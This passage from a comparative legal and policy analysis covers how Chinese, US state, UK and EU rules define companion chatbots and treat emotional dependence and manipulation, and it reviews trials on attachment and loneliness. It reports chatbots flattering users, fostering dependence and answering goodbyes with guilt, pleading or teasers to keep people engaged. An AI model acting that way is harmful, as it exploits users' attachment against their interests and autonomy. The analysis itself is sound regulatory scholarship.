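| Excluded games | Game characters that stick to the game and cannot discuss such topics as mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct | No separate exclusion |
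| Excluded devices | Stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses | No separate exclusion |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls California's definition slightly broader because it does not mention memory or unprompted questions. The difference is larger for general-purpose chatbots, since a company can choose not to build one that starts conversations about feelings but can hardly build a good one that is incapable of having them.

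The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims similarly writes that, unless an exclusion applies, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether SB 243 covers it, and that more chatbots are likely to meet the definition as their abilities grow. Before the bill became law, another firm, Crowell & Moring, warned in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that plaintiffs might argue that either human-like features or a continuing relationship would be enough for the law to cover a chatbot. That argument goes further than the text, which joins the two with "and" and ties both to the user's social needs. But a company may have to pay for such a lawsuit even if it wins.

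Singer and Sheehan find both state laws somewhat ambiguous about general-purpose chatbots that people use for company. New York's is less ambiguous, since a company can point to its design documents and advertising. California's exclusion for productivity tools covers bots "used only" for the listed purposes, but the statute does not specify whose use counts. A vendor will cite the purpose for which it supplies the bot, while an injured user will cite how the bot was actually used.

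SB 243 is clearer than the Chinese rules about which company is responsible. Its duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the companion platform available to users in California. A firm that only licenses its language model to someone else's app does not clearly count as an operator.

### The United Kingdom: three routes into the Online Safety Act

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) describes three ways a chatbot can fall under the Online Safety Act. The Act's criteria for coverage do not mention companionship.

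The first way the Act can cover a chatbot is as a user-to-user service, one that lets people share messages, images or other content with each other. A companion app can qualify if users make characters and publish them for others to talk to. If someone posts a chatbot's output on social media, the Act treats it like any other post there.

A chatbot can also be a search service if it lets users search more than one website or database. Many general-purpose assistants now search the web before they answer, so they qualify.

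Finally, the Act covers services that publish pornographic images, video or audio, including through a chatbot. These services must use highly effective age assurance to keep children out. A chatbot that offers sexual role-play only in text is not covered on this ground.

None of these routes applies to a standalone companion app in which one user exchanges only text messages with one character, provided that the character draws only on its training and what the user has told it, and the user cannot share anything with others through the app. The gap is thus widest for companions that cut users off from other people and outside sources, the design most likely to worry anyone concerned about isolation. This is an accident of the Act's structure, because Parliament was regulating the spread of content between people, which doesn't happen in a private chat with a machine.

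Ministers are consulting on a new category of AI services, which regulations under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 could create to close the gap. A chatbot would then be covered because it is an AI service, and a company could no longer leave or enter the regime by switching a search function off or on. The new category does not need to distinguish companions from other chatbots, since the proposals concern illegal content. The government's separate plan for under-18s does need that distinction because it restricts "intimate functionalities", a term that will have to be defined.

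### The European Union: general rules without a companion category

The AI Act imposes different duties on different kinds of AI but has no separate category for companion chatbots. The bans in Article 5 and the disclosure duty in Article 50 apply to these chatbots whether or not a user has a relationship with them. Article 5 applies to all AI systems. Article 50 applies because companion chatbots interact directly with people, who must be told that they are dealing with an AI unless this is already obvious.

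The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, many of which the Act lists by area of use, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Companionship is not on the list. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add new uses only within the listed areas, and companionship does not obviously belong to any of them. To add a new area, Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act. Geopolitechs thinks emotional AI would fit among the systems the Commission can add, because dependence is itself a kind of vulnerability, but the limits in Article 7 make this harder than it suggests. Duan and colleagues report that members of the European Parliament are pressing to have AI companions classed as high-risk.

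Some companions can already count as high-risk because the Act puts emotion recognition systems in that category. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can come from a voice or face but not from the wording of a message. A voice companion that infers from a tremor that the user is upset may therefore be high-risk, while a text companion that infers the same from "I can't stop crying" is not. The distinction makes sense for cameras in shops and call centres, where people may not know that a machine is analysing them, but it has little to do with how attached users become to a companion.

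The Digital Services Act also fits chatbots poorly. Most of its rules on design and the protection of minors apply to online platforms, which store information from users and disseminate it to the public. In a private conversation, the chatbot writes for one person and nobody else sees its replies. A public library of user-made characters looks more like a platform, but the conversations with those characters do not.

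A chatbot that searches the web may instead count as an online search engine. The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users there in the six months to September 2025. But the duties apply only after the Commission formally designates a service, and at the start of 2026 it had not designated ChatGPT. Designation would require OpenAI to assess serious risks to users' mental well-being, among other things. If it covered ChatGPT only as a search engine, however, OpenAI could argue that it did not extend to a conversation about heartbreak in which the chatbot does not search the web.

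Consumer law has the fewest problems of scope. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies whenever a business deals with a consumer, whatever the product. Its main limit is that it protects only consumers, meaning people acting for purposes outside their trade or profession.

### One assistant under four systems

Suppose a company sells individual subscriptions to an assistant for drafting emails and summarising documents. One adult subscriber uses it for work during the day and tells it about his failing marriage every night. The assistant answers kindly and remembers their earlier conversations. It has no invented persona, never starts a conversation and cannot search the web.

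The outcome under the Chinese rules is uncertain. The exclusion for work assistants may not help the company, because the conversations are emotional and continue from night to night. Its better argument is that it provides an office tool, and that one customer's habit does not change the service. Doubao's and Qwen's responses to the rules suggest that Chinese companies would rely on this argument for an assistant without a persona. Under Hong's test, by contrast, the nightly conversations would probably count if the model's own reading of the text amounts to emotion recognition.

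California's law probably applies. The assistant responds like a person, keeps a relationship going and can evidently meet this man's need to talk. To be exempt, the company would have to show that the assistant is used only for productivity, and his chat history is evidence against that. Because the definition depends on what the assistant can do, the company would owe the law's general duties to all its users in California, including those who never mention their feelings.

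New York's law probably does not apply. The assistant has a memory and sustains a personal dialogue, but it doesn't ask emotional questions unprompted, and the company designed and marketed it for efficiency.

The UK's Online Safety Act does not currently cover the assistant, as long as users cannot share content through it and it cannot produce pornography. The planned regulations could extend the Act to it, but only for illegal content, which these conversations do not contain.

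In the EU, the AI Act's notice requirement and bans apply, but its high-risk rules do not. The Digital Services Act barely applies to a private exchange. Consumer law protects the man if he bought the subscription mainly for private purposes. If he bought it for his job, he may not count as a consumer, even though the relevant conversations took place at home.

Small changes to the product would alter several of these answers without altering what he says at night.

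| Change | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|
| The company adds web search | Brings the assistant under the UK's Online Safety Act as a search service; may make it a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act |
| The company advertises it as someone to talk to | Weakens the New York exclusion for efficiency tools and the company's main argument in China |
| It starts asking how the user feels | Supplies the missing trait in New York, though the exclusion may still apply |
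| It infers mood from the user's voice | May make it high-risk under the EU's AI Act |
| An employer provides its own assistant, for staff only | Probably takes it outside the Chinese rules; excluded in New York |

### Defining a companion by product, use or design

New York's law comes closest to defining companion chatbots as a type of product. A company can therefore tell before launch whether the law applies, and developers of other software, such as spreadsheets, do not need expertise in emotional attachment. However, people also become attached to products that were not sold as companions, as the protests over GPT-4o showed, and a product definition does not cover these users. A company can also affect whether the law applies to it by changing how it words its advertisements.

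Goutbeek prefers to define companions by use, because the law would then cover any chatbot with which someone develops a relationship. But a company would have to analyse private conversations to find out whether the law applied. It would also need a threshold for when a relationship has formed. Someone who mentions a bereavement once has not formed a relationship with the chatbot, but someone who talks about it for thirty nights may have, with no clear point at which the relationship began.

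A regulator could avoid this by asking how people use the service overall, but that test could overlook many people who use a very large service for companionship. If 1% of a chatbot's 100 million monthly users confided in it regularly, companionship would not be its main use. Yet that would be a million people, ten times the 100,000 monthly users at which the Chinese rules require a companion service to file a security assessment.

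The remaining option is to use design features, such as a persona, a long memory or messages that the chatbot sends unprompted. An engineer can check for these before launch without reading anyone's conversations. While the Chinese rules were still a draft, Singer and Sheehan raised a similar idea as one possible middle ground between covering only companions and covering all chatbots. The rules could target a type of behaviour that different AI products display. The engineering association IEEE has taken this approach in IEEE 7014.1-2026, a recommended practice on emulated empathy (the appearance of caring) in general-purpose AI systems that act as partners. Emulated empathy does not depend on whether the company calls its product a companion or an assistant, or on whether a machine can feel anything. The practice is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding.

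Emulated empathy alone would be too broad a test for which chatbots a law covers. Developers train nearly all chatbots to respond considerately, and a chatbot should not ignore a user who reports a death in the family. The concept works better for deciding how much a provider must do. A chatbot that offers condolences and returns to the task shows some emulated empathy. One that says it missed the user, remembers the anniversary and asks him to stay longer shows much more, and its developer can change each of those behaviours separately.

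A single design feature may not show whether a chatbot is a companion. Office assistants and companions both use memory, whether to keep track of a long project or a user's marriage, so a law that treated memory alone as a sign of companionship would burden many office tools. Combinations of features are more informative. Under New York's list, for example, memory counts only if the chatbot also asks unprompted emotional questions and keeps up a continuing personal dialogue. If the state dropped its exclusion for products marketed as efficiency tools, the list would cover office assistants that behaved like virtual girlfriends as well as virtual girlfriends themselves.

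That would still leave out the man with the failing marriage, since his assistant never brings up his feelings unprompted. A definition broad enough to include him would cover almost every capable chatbot, as California's does. How much that matters depends on what the law requires. A broad definition suits a protocol for users who talk about suicide, because the protocol is useful in any chatbot that can hold a personal conversation. The Chinese rules require collecting an emergency contact from every user, which is much harder to justify for people who only want help with a spreadsheet.

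## Emotional dependence as a harm

Of the four systems, only China's forbids companies to make adults emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Western law deals with dependence indirectly, mostly through rules on addictive design that protect only children or that legislators wrote with social media in mind. In *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence*, Xin Yanyan (2026) compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws and traces the difference to their assumptions about users. In the American approach, users decide for themselves how close to get to a chatbot and bear the consequences, and the law intervenes only at extremes such as suicide. The Chinese approach assumes that people in relationships with chatbots are vulnerable and that the state should protect their ties to other people.

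Dependence is different from heavy use, loneliness or losing touch with people, although they often occur together. One person may talk to a chatbot for three hours a day and not miss it on holiday. Another may have been lonely for years before installing the app, and a third may depend on it but still see friends every weekend. Regulators and researchers often use one of these as a proxy for another, especially time spent using the chatbot, which is the easiest to measure.

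Estimates of how many people are dependent vary with the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, uses a narrow one that includes intense craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. It cites OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported in October 2025. But attachment is a weaker condition than dependence, and OpenAI itself chose which signs to count.

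### Article 8(5): catering, dependence and damaged relationships

Article 8 of the Chinese companion rules lists what nobody may do when providing a companion service. Item 5 combines excessive catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and, in Latham & Watkins' English wording, "damaging users' real interpersonal relationships". It applies to users of all ages. The first four items prohibit generating certain content, but item 5, in City-Yuwa's translation, prohibits conduct. A regulator can therefore examine months of replies together, even if each would be harmless on its own.

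Duan and colleagues call item 5 the "emotional dependence red line". They reason that an AI companion that is always patient and positive can make real people seem disappointing, and that the user's social skills may weaken. On this explanation, dependence matters mainly because it harms the user's relationships with other people.

It is unclear whether a company must do all three things to break the rule. City-Yuwa translates item 5 as a single chain, in which catering induces dependence and so damages relationships. Latham & Watkins gives a list joined by "and". Duan and colleagues' Chinese summary places catering and inducing dependence side by side, followed by the damage to relationships, so either of the first two might be enough if damage follows. A stricter regulator could treat each element as a separate offence. The choice of reading would decide most cases, as four hypothetical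 services show.

| Service | All three elements required | Damage required, plus catering or induced dependence | Any one element enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters everyone, but nobody becomes dependent or neglects friends | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| Flatters a user into dependence, but his friendships survive | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| Makes a user dependent through guilt rather than flattery, and he drops his friends | No breach | Breach | Breach |
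| Flatters a user into dependence, and he drops his friends | Breach | Breach | Breach |

Item 6 suggests that a violation of item 5 requires actual damage. It prohibits using emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions and, like item 5, ends by naming a harm, here to the user's lawful rights and interests. If the conduct alone were enough, the closing words of both items would be superfluous. But a rule meant to prevent harm is of little use if the regulator has to wait until a marriage has broken down. The CAC could avoid this by treating damage to relationships as the expected result of dependence, without having to prove it in each case.

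Requiring proof that a chatbot damaged a user's relationships would also protect the loneliest users least, because a user with no friends or family has no relationships to damage. The regulator could avoid this by also counting friendships that these users might otherwise have made.

### Article 10: the purpose of the service

Article 10 fills part of this gap. It bans providers from aiming to replace social contact, control users' psychology, or induce addiction or dependence, even if no user has been injured and no relationship damaged. A company could therefore break the ban on the day of launch, before anyone had become attached. The article also requires providers to be able to guide users on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health.

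It is hard to prove that a company intended to make users dependent. Few companies would state that goal in a business plan. Almost all set targets for how many users return after thirty days, but a useful product can also have a high return rate. The company's own tests would provide stronger evidence. Suppose it tests two versions of a companion and finds that one leaves more users distressed when a conversation ends, but also leads more of them to renew. If it releases that version because of the renewals, a regulator can reasonably say that it aimed at dependence. A company that never measures distress leaves no such record, which gives companies a reason not to measure it.

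A user can also become dependent even if the company neither intended it nor catered to him excessively. The company must then warn him once it notices, but his dependence does not by itself put the company in breach of Article 8(5) or Article 10. The Chinese rules thus prohibit companies from making an adult's dependence a business aim and require them to manage the risk of it, but not to prevent every case.

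### How a regulator could show dependence

Article 23 lists what providers should concentrate on in their security assessments, including the number of users, their ages, the time they spend and how the provider handles complaints. The list does not include a measure of dependence.

Time spent with a chatbot is a poor measure of dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) studied how young adults see their own dependence on AI and compared several measures of use. How often people used chatbots, and how their use had changed over time, differed significantly between the groups in the study, but the length of a single session did not. Existing questionnaires on AI dependence also fitted poorly with whether participants considered themselves dependent. The study covers reliance on AI for work as well as for emotional needs, so it is only indirect evidence about companions, but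 it suggests that a provincial regulator would learn more by asking how many users open the app more often each month than by asking for the average session length.

Each part of Article 8(5) needs its own evidence. To test for catering, an inspector could pose as a user with an obviously bad plan, such as cutting off a sister over a trivial quarrel, and see how often the companion approves. The best way to test whether the design induces dependence is to assign users at random to different versions and compare how hard they find it to cut down their use. Damage to relationships is the hardest to establish, because the company sees only what a user writes about friends and family, and searching private chats for signs of a failing friendship would be intrusive. An experiment can show that a design harms relationships on average, but not that it ended a particular one.

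### The nearest Western rules

The EU comes closest to the Chinese position through the Digital Services Act. The act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to users' physical and mental well-being, and its preamble mentions interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions. These duties protect adults as well as children. In 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users with points for watching videos and similar tasks. TikTok withdrew the reward scheme from the EU, and the Commission made its commitment to do so legally binding.

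In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's main app also broke the act. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how long minors spent on it at night. The alleged breach was a failure to assess and reduce the risk, so the Commission did not have to identify a user whose life the app had damaged. That makes the EU rule easier to apply than Article 8(5) for the services it covers, but most companion apps are too small to be covered.

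The planned Digital Fairness Act could cover smaller services. Besides restrictions on advertising, Goutbeek proposes a duty of care for AI systems in emotionally sensitive settings, and independent ratings of companion designs modelled on Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme for new cars. Ratings would suit dependence well because testers could compare designs without proving what happened to any one user. Goutbeek also points out that a clinical study of a chatbot's psychological harms would cause the law to classify the chatbot as a medical device, which blocks much of the research regulators need.

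American laws on addictive feeds protect only minors. California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both enacted in 2024, restrict feeds that use data about a child to choose posts for that child, unless a parent agrees. Both laws define "addictive" by how the feed works, so nobody has to show that any child is addicted. This approach is practical, but it does not extend to companion chatbots, because they write their own replies and both laws define a feed as a selection of material that other users have posted or shared.

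California nearly adopted a rule for companion chatbots that would have protected adults too. An early version of SB 243 required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use it more. Unpredictable rewards keep people playing slot machines because the next try might pay. In a companion app, the reward might be a rare message or a new side of the character's personality. Legislators removed this requirement before they passed the bill.

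Two of the state laws that take effect in January 2027 address emotional dependence again, but only for minors. Washington's law explicitly mentions emotional dependence and prohibits techniques designed to isolate a child from family and friends or make the chatbot the child's only source of emotional support. Oregon's law brings back a limit on unpredictable rewards.

The UK has no comparable rule for adults. The Online Safety Act deals with harmful content, and the planned restrictions on romantic companion chatbots would apply only to under-18s. General consumer law may help an adult if a company exploits their attachment to sell them something, but there is no obvious breach if they just can't stop talking to the chatbot.

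### What makes people attached

The 3,532-person trial that Goutbeek cites is the best evidence that a chatbot's design can cause attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) now reports 3,534 participants across two studies. In the main study, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to it once and answered questions again a month later.

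The researchers used a steering vector to vary how strongly the AI sought a relationship. A language model represents a conversation internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers found the direction in which those numbers shift when the model behaves like someone seeking a friend. As the model wrote, they added λ times that direction to its internal state. They used five values of λ, from −1, which made the model cold and formal, to +1, which made it very warm and personal. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British politics, with a model that either remembered earlier conversations or did not.

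At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and the difference grew over the weeks. At the end of the study, these participants were also almost 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and Kirk and colleagues think the two diverged here, as they do in addictions.

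At the individual level, about 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Roughly one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. These are early signs of dependence in a general population. Nobody diagnosed a disorder, and people who show this pattern may still be able to stop.

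Attachment peaked when the chatbot's warmth was set to a moderate level of about +0.5 and fell at +1, apparently because people found the warmest version off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on the same scale. China's ban on excessive catering could therefore catch fawning chatbots that people tire of but miss the pleasantly warm ones to which they become attached. Memory had little effect on most outcomes, although lawmakers often regard it as a sign that a chatbot is a companion.

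Using relationship-seeking AI for a month had no detectable effect on people's mental health or social lives. People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health afterward than those who discussed politics, but the difference was very small (0.06 of a standard deviation). Everyone in the main study used an AI, so these comparisons are between kinds of AI. Goutbeek's point that frequent use brought no gain in well-being has weaker support, because participants were not randomly assigned to the one-month or single-session study.

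Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people in 2025. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones but less emotional dependence, so loneliness cannot serve as a measure of dependence.

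The trial's better-known result is that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how far to go beyond the five minutes, and lonely people may have chosen to talk more. The scoping review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes from this kind of evidence that the outcome depends on how people use a chatbot and how vulnerable they are, as well as on whether they have access to one.

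### Whether companions relieve loneliness

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that 15 minutes with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, whereas watching videos did not help. In a week-long study, the companion reduced loneliness repeatedly. Feeling heard explained much of the effect. This relief may matter a good deal to someone who is alone. But the studies measured feelings around short sessions and did not follow people long enough to show whether they became dependent or saw less of their friends.

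Longer trials are less encouraging. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 296 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, some texted with a supportive chatbot the researchers had designed, some with another randomly chosen first-year student, and the rest wrote a short journal entry. The chatbot did not bring the same benefits as the fellow student. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, it seemed to ease bad moods, and there was no sign that it made anyone lonelier. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, adds that students have many chances to meet people, and that a chatbot companion might do more for isolated groups such as the elderly.

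*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The two groups did not differ in loneliness or in their relationships, but the trial was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Social use of chatbots seems to be associated with greater loneliness over a year. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a survey of 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia, who answered questions about both up to four times. Following the same people shows whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, but something else, such as a divorce, could still make a person both lonelier and more likely to confide in a chatbot.

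Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest experimental evidence in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They blocked 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States from using more than thirty AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also met others in person more often. Among the 442 people who answered again two weeks after the block ended, the two-week group was still less lonely. Their mood and general well-being did not change measurably.

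About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. During the break, some participants asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would have put to the chatbot. An assistant can thus reduce contact between people without anyone becoming emotionally dependent on it, and a law on companion chatbots does not address this effect. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break, but the benefit did not depend on how much time they spent on it each day.

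The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded anyone too dependent to accept, so the study provides little evidence about the users China's rules focus on most.

### Whether companions damage real relationships

One trial comes close to testing the reasoning behind Article 8(5). In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The flattering version endorsed people's views, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides.

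People who had talked to the flattering AI were less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people around them, and were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice. But they spent just as much time with other people as the neutral group did. This supports Duan and colleagues' explanation, since expectations seem to change before behaviour does. A slightly less satisfying friendship may not legally count as a damaged one, however, and three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually drop friends they find less rewarding.

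The evidence over longer periods is only correlational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people with less in-person contact had lower well-being. How involved someone had been a year earlier did not directly predict well-being. Because chatbot use and in-person contact were measured at the same time, chatbots may have displaced friends, or people who had lost friends may have turned to chatbots. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not take the second survey, and they may have fared differently.

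Chinese studies have similar findings but share this weakness. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, surveyed 843 companion users aged 18 to 29. The more they used companions, the more they said that AI had taken time from seeing people (a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But heavier use was only weakly associated with reported seeing of friends or family less often (−0.11). People may overestimate how much time a companion has displaced, or the questions may partly measure the same thing twice, since one asked whether the respondent now spends time chatting with AI that used to go to friends and family. Regulators should be cautious about relying on users' own accounts of how chatbots affected their friendships.

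Xiao also found that perceived loss of contact was linked to loneliness among people who define themselves at least moderately through their close relationships, but found no clear link among others. The damage that Article 8(5) describes may therefore matter much more to some users than to others, even within one country.

In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) measured dependence by asking 666 adults from Chinese companion communities about such things as difficulty cutting down, distress without access, and putting the AI before talking to people. Users scored higher if they found their companion more human-like or said that it met their needs for autonomy, competence and connection. The link with met needs is the most useful result, because it suggests that a companion can be hard to give up because it gives users what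 they need. The survey took place at a single point in time and used no clinical threshold, so it cannot show what caused the dependence or how many people have a disorder.

### Paternalism towards lonely adults

The main objection to rules on dependence is that they are paternalistic. Adults may spend every evening on video games or stay in an unhappy marriage, and the state does not normally intervene just to make them better off. On this view, a lonely man who finds comfort in a chatbot is the best judge of what it is worth to him. The harms in the trials are small on average, while the loss of a companion he talks to every day is immediate and certain.

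Many Chinese users made this argument when companies removed AI companions in the summer of 2026. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 posts, 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies on the social network RedNote. Users disputed that their attachment was an unhealthy dependency, and said they had turned to AI because of loneliness, family conflict or a lack of other support. One wrote that removing it "can leave them with even fewer resources". They called the restrictions one-size-fits-all because the same measures seemed to affect both adults and children, and both casual and long-standing users.

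Most of the alternatives they proposed were moderate, including stronger protection for minors, time reminders, limits on particular functions and a free choice of roles for adults. Some would have accepted identity checks or a fee to keep their companions. People who post about losing a companion are probably unusually attached, and Yuan and colleagues do not claim that they represent users in general. But the study does show that some adults understood the risk as the regulators described it and still wanted the relationship.

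Defenders of the rules can reply that Articles 8(5) and 10 restrict companies, not users. An adult in China may still have a virtual partner and depend on it as much as he likes, but the company may not aim to make him dependent. Many countries regulate casinos on similar grounds, leaving adults free to gamble while limiting what casinos may do to keep them playing.

Part of the reply is that wanting to continue with a companion may not show that it is good for the user. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 55% chose to continue with the flattering one. That kind of AI made people less satisfied with their social lives in the three-week trial. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking AI increased people's wish for more AI companionship. If a product creates part of the demand for it, that demand is weaker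 evidence of its value. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that are not fully voluntary, from hard paternalism, which overrides even informed and voluntary ones. A ban on engineering dependence can be defended as soft paternalism.

That defence does not cover everything that happened in July. ByteDance and Alibaba removed their tools for creating personas altogether, although the rules did not require companies to take personas away from adults. For a user who lost a companion, it makes little difference whether the law or a cautious company was responsible. The trials do not support sudden removal either, because none of them tested what happens when a company ends a relationship that someone relies on. They compared warmer designs with cooler ones, or had volunteers agree to give up AI for two weeks, so the evidence for changing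 how companions behave is much stronger than the evidence for taking them away.

Xin, who broadly supports the Chinese approach, acknowledges that the balance between protecting users and respecting their autonomy is still unresolved. The rules now decide who needs special protection mainly by age, and Dong and Wang propose also considering users' mental state. A healthy adult could then keep a demanding virtual girlfriend, while someone with severe depression would get more safeguards. But the company would have to assess users' mental health, and many adults would find that more intrusive than limits on the app's flattery.

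## Manipulation and the legal tests for it

Laws on manipulation typically require an improper method of influence and a choice that the person would not otherwise have made. A user can depend on a companion chatbot without ever making such a choice. Many of these laws also require harm, and they differ on how serious it must be, which decisions count and whether the company's intentions matter. Companion apps' replies to a user's goodbye are a good test case, because researchers have measured how often these replies are manipulative and how well they work.

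### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of the conversations in three sets of chat logs, and more often in longer conversations. A farewell is easy for software to detect and comes just as the company is about to lose the user's attention.

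The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 on each of six companion apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) contained at least one manipulative tactic. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced none, so a companion app can work without such replies.

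The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In 21%, the chatbot implied that it would suffer if the user left, and in 20% it pressed the user for an answer. Other replies hinted at something the user would miss by leaving (16%) or described physically holding the user back (13%).

These percentages are shares of farewells, and most conversations do not contain one. If users of these apps say goodbye as often as users in the chat logs did, the apps would respond manipulatively to a goodbye in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. The companies did not necessarily write the tactics. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users create the characters on Character.AI, so a character may cling because a user wrote him as a possessive boyfriend.

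In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a scripted goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who received a neutral reply stayed for 16 seconds on average. Those told "Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed for 42 seconds and sent four times as many messages. A teaser, in which the chatbot said it had "one more thing" to say before they went, kept people for 98 seconds. In a second experiment, the teaser worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not need an established relationship.

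Curiosity explained much of the teaser's effect, while anger led people to send more messages in response to the other tactics. Many replied out of politeness, and enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. Of those who kept writing, 75% said again that they were leaving. But the participants said goodbye because the study told them to, and people with their own reason to leave may be harder to delay. The experiment shows that such replies delay people briefly. It was too short to show any lasting harm.

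In another study, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and imagined using the app. The pleading reply raised their intention to quit from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale. The teaser, which had kept people longest, did not raise it. A regulator relying on complaints will therefore hear more about the clumsy tactics than about the most effective one.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the course of their work. To show a breach, a regulator has to establish that:

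1. the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. their objective or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision;
3. the person therefore makes a decision that they would not have made otherwise; and
4. this causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It does not require a particular technique, but the distorted behaviour must again lead to significant harm. The regulator does not have to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, because the law assumes that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

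The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission reads these terms. The guidelines are not binding, as Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, so a court could read Article 5 differently. The Commission wants a narrow reading because breaches carry the act's highest fines.

Two of the Commission's examples deal directly with companions. The first, an example of psychological harm under Article 5(1)(a), is an app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users emotionally dependent, which encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to suicidal behaviour or violence. The second is a lawful companion whose human-like design makes users more engaged but is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency". The two apps might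 have the same features, so a company needs to know how its product affects users, as well as how it is designed, to tell whether it is lawful.

Emotional dependence therefore matters in EU law mainly when it leads to a more serious harm. The Commission also mentions a chatbot that uses advertisements to exploit users' emotional dependence and push them into very harmful financial decisions. Goutbeek fears something similar from advertising in ChatGPT.

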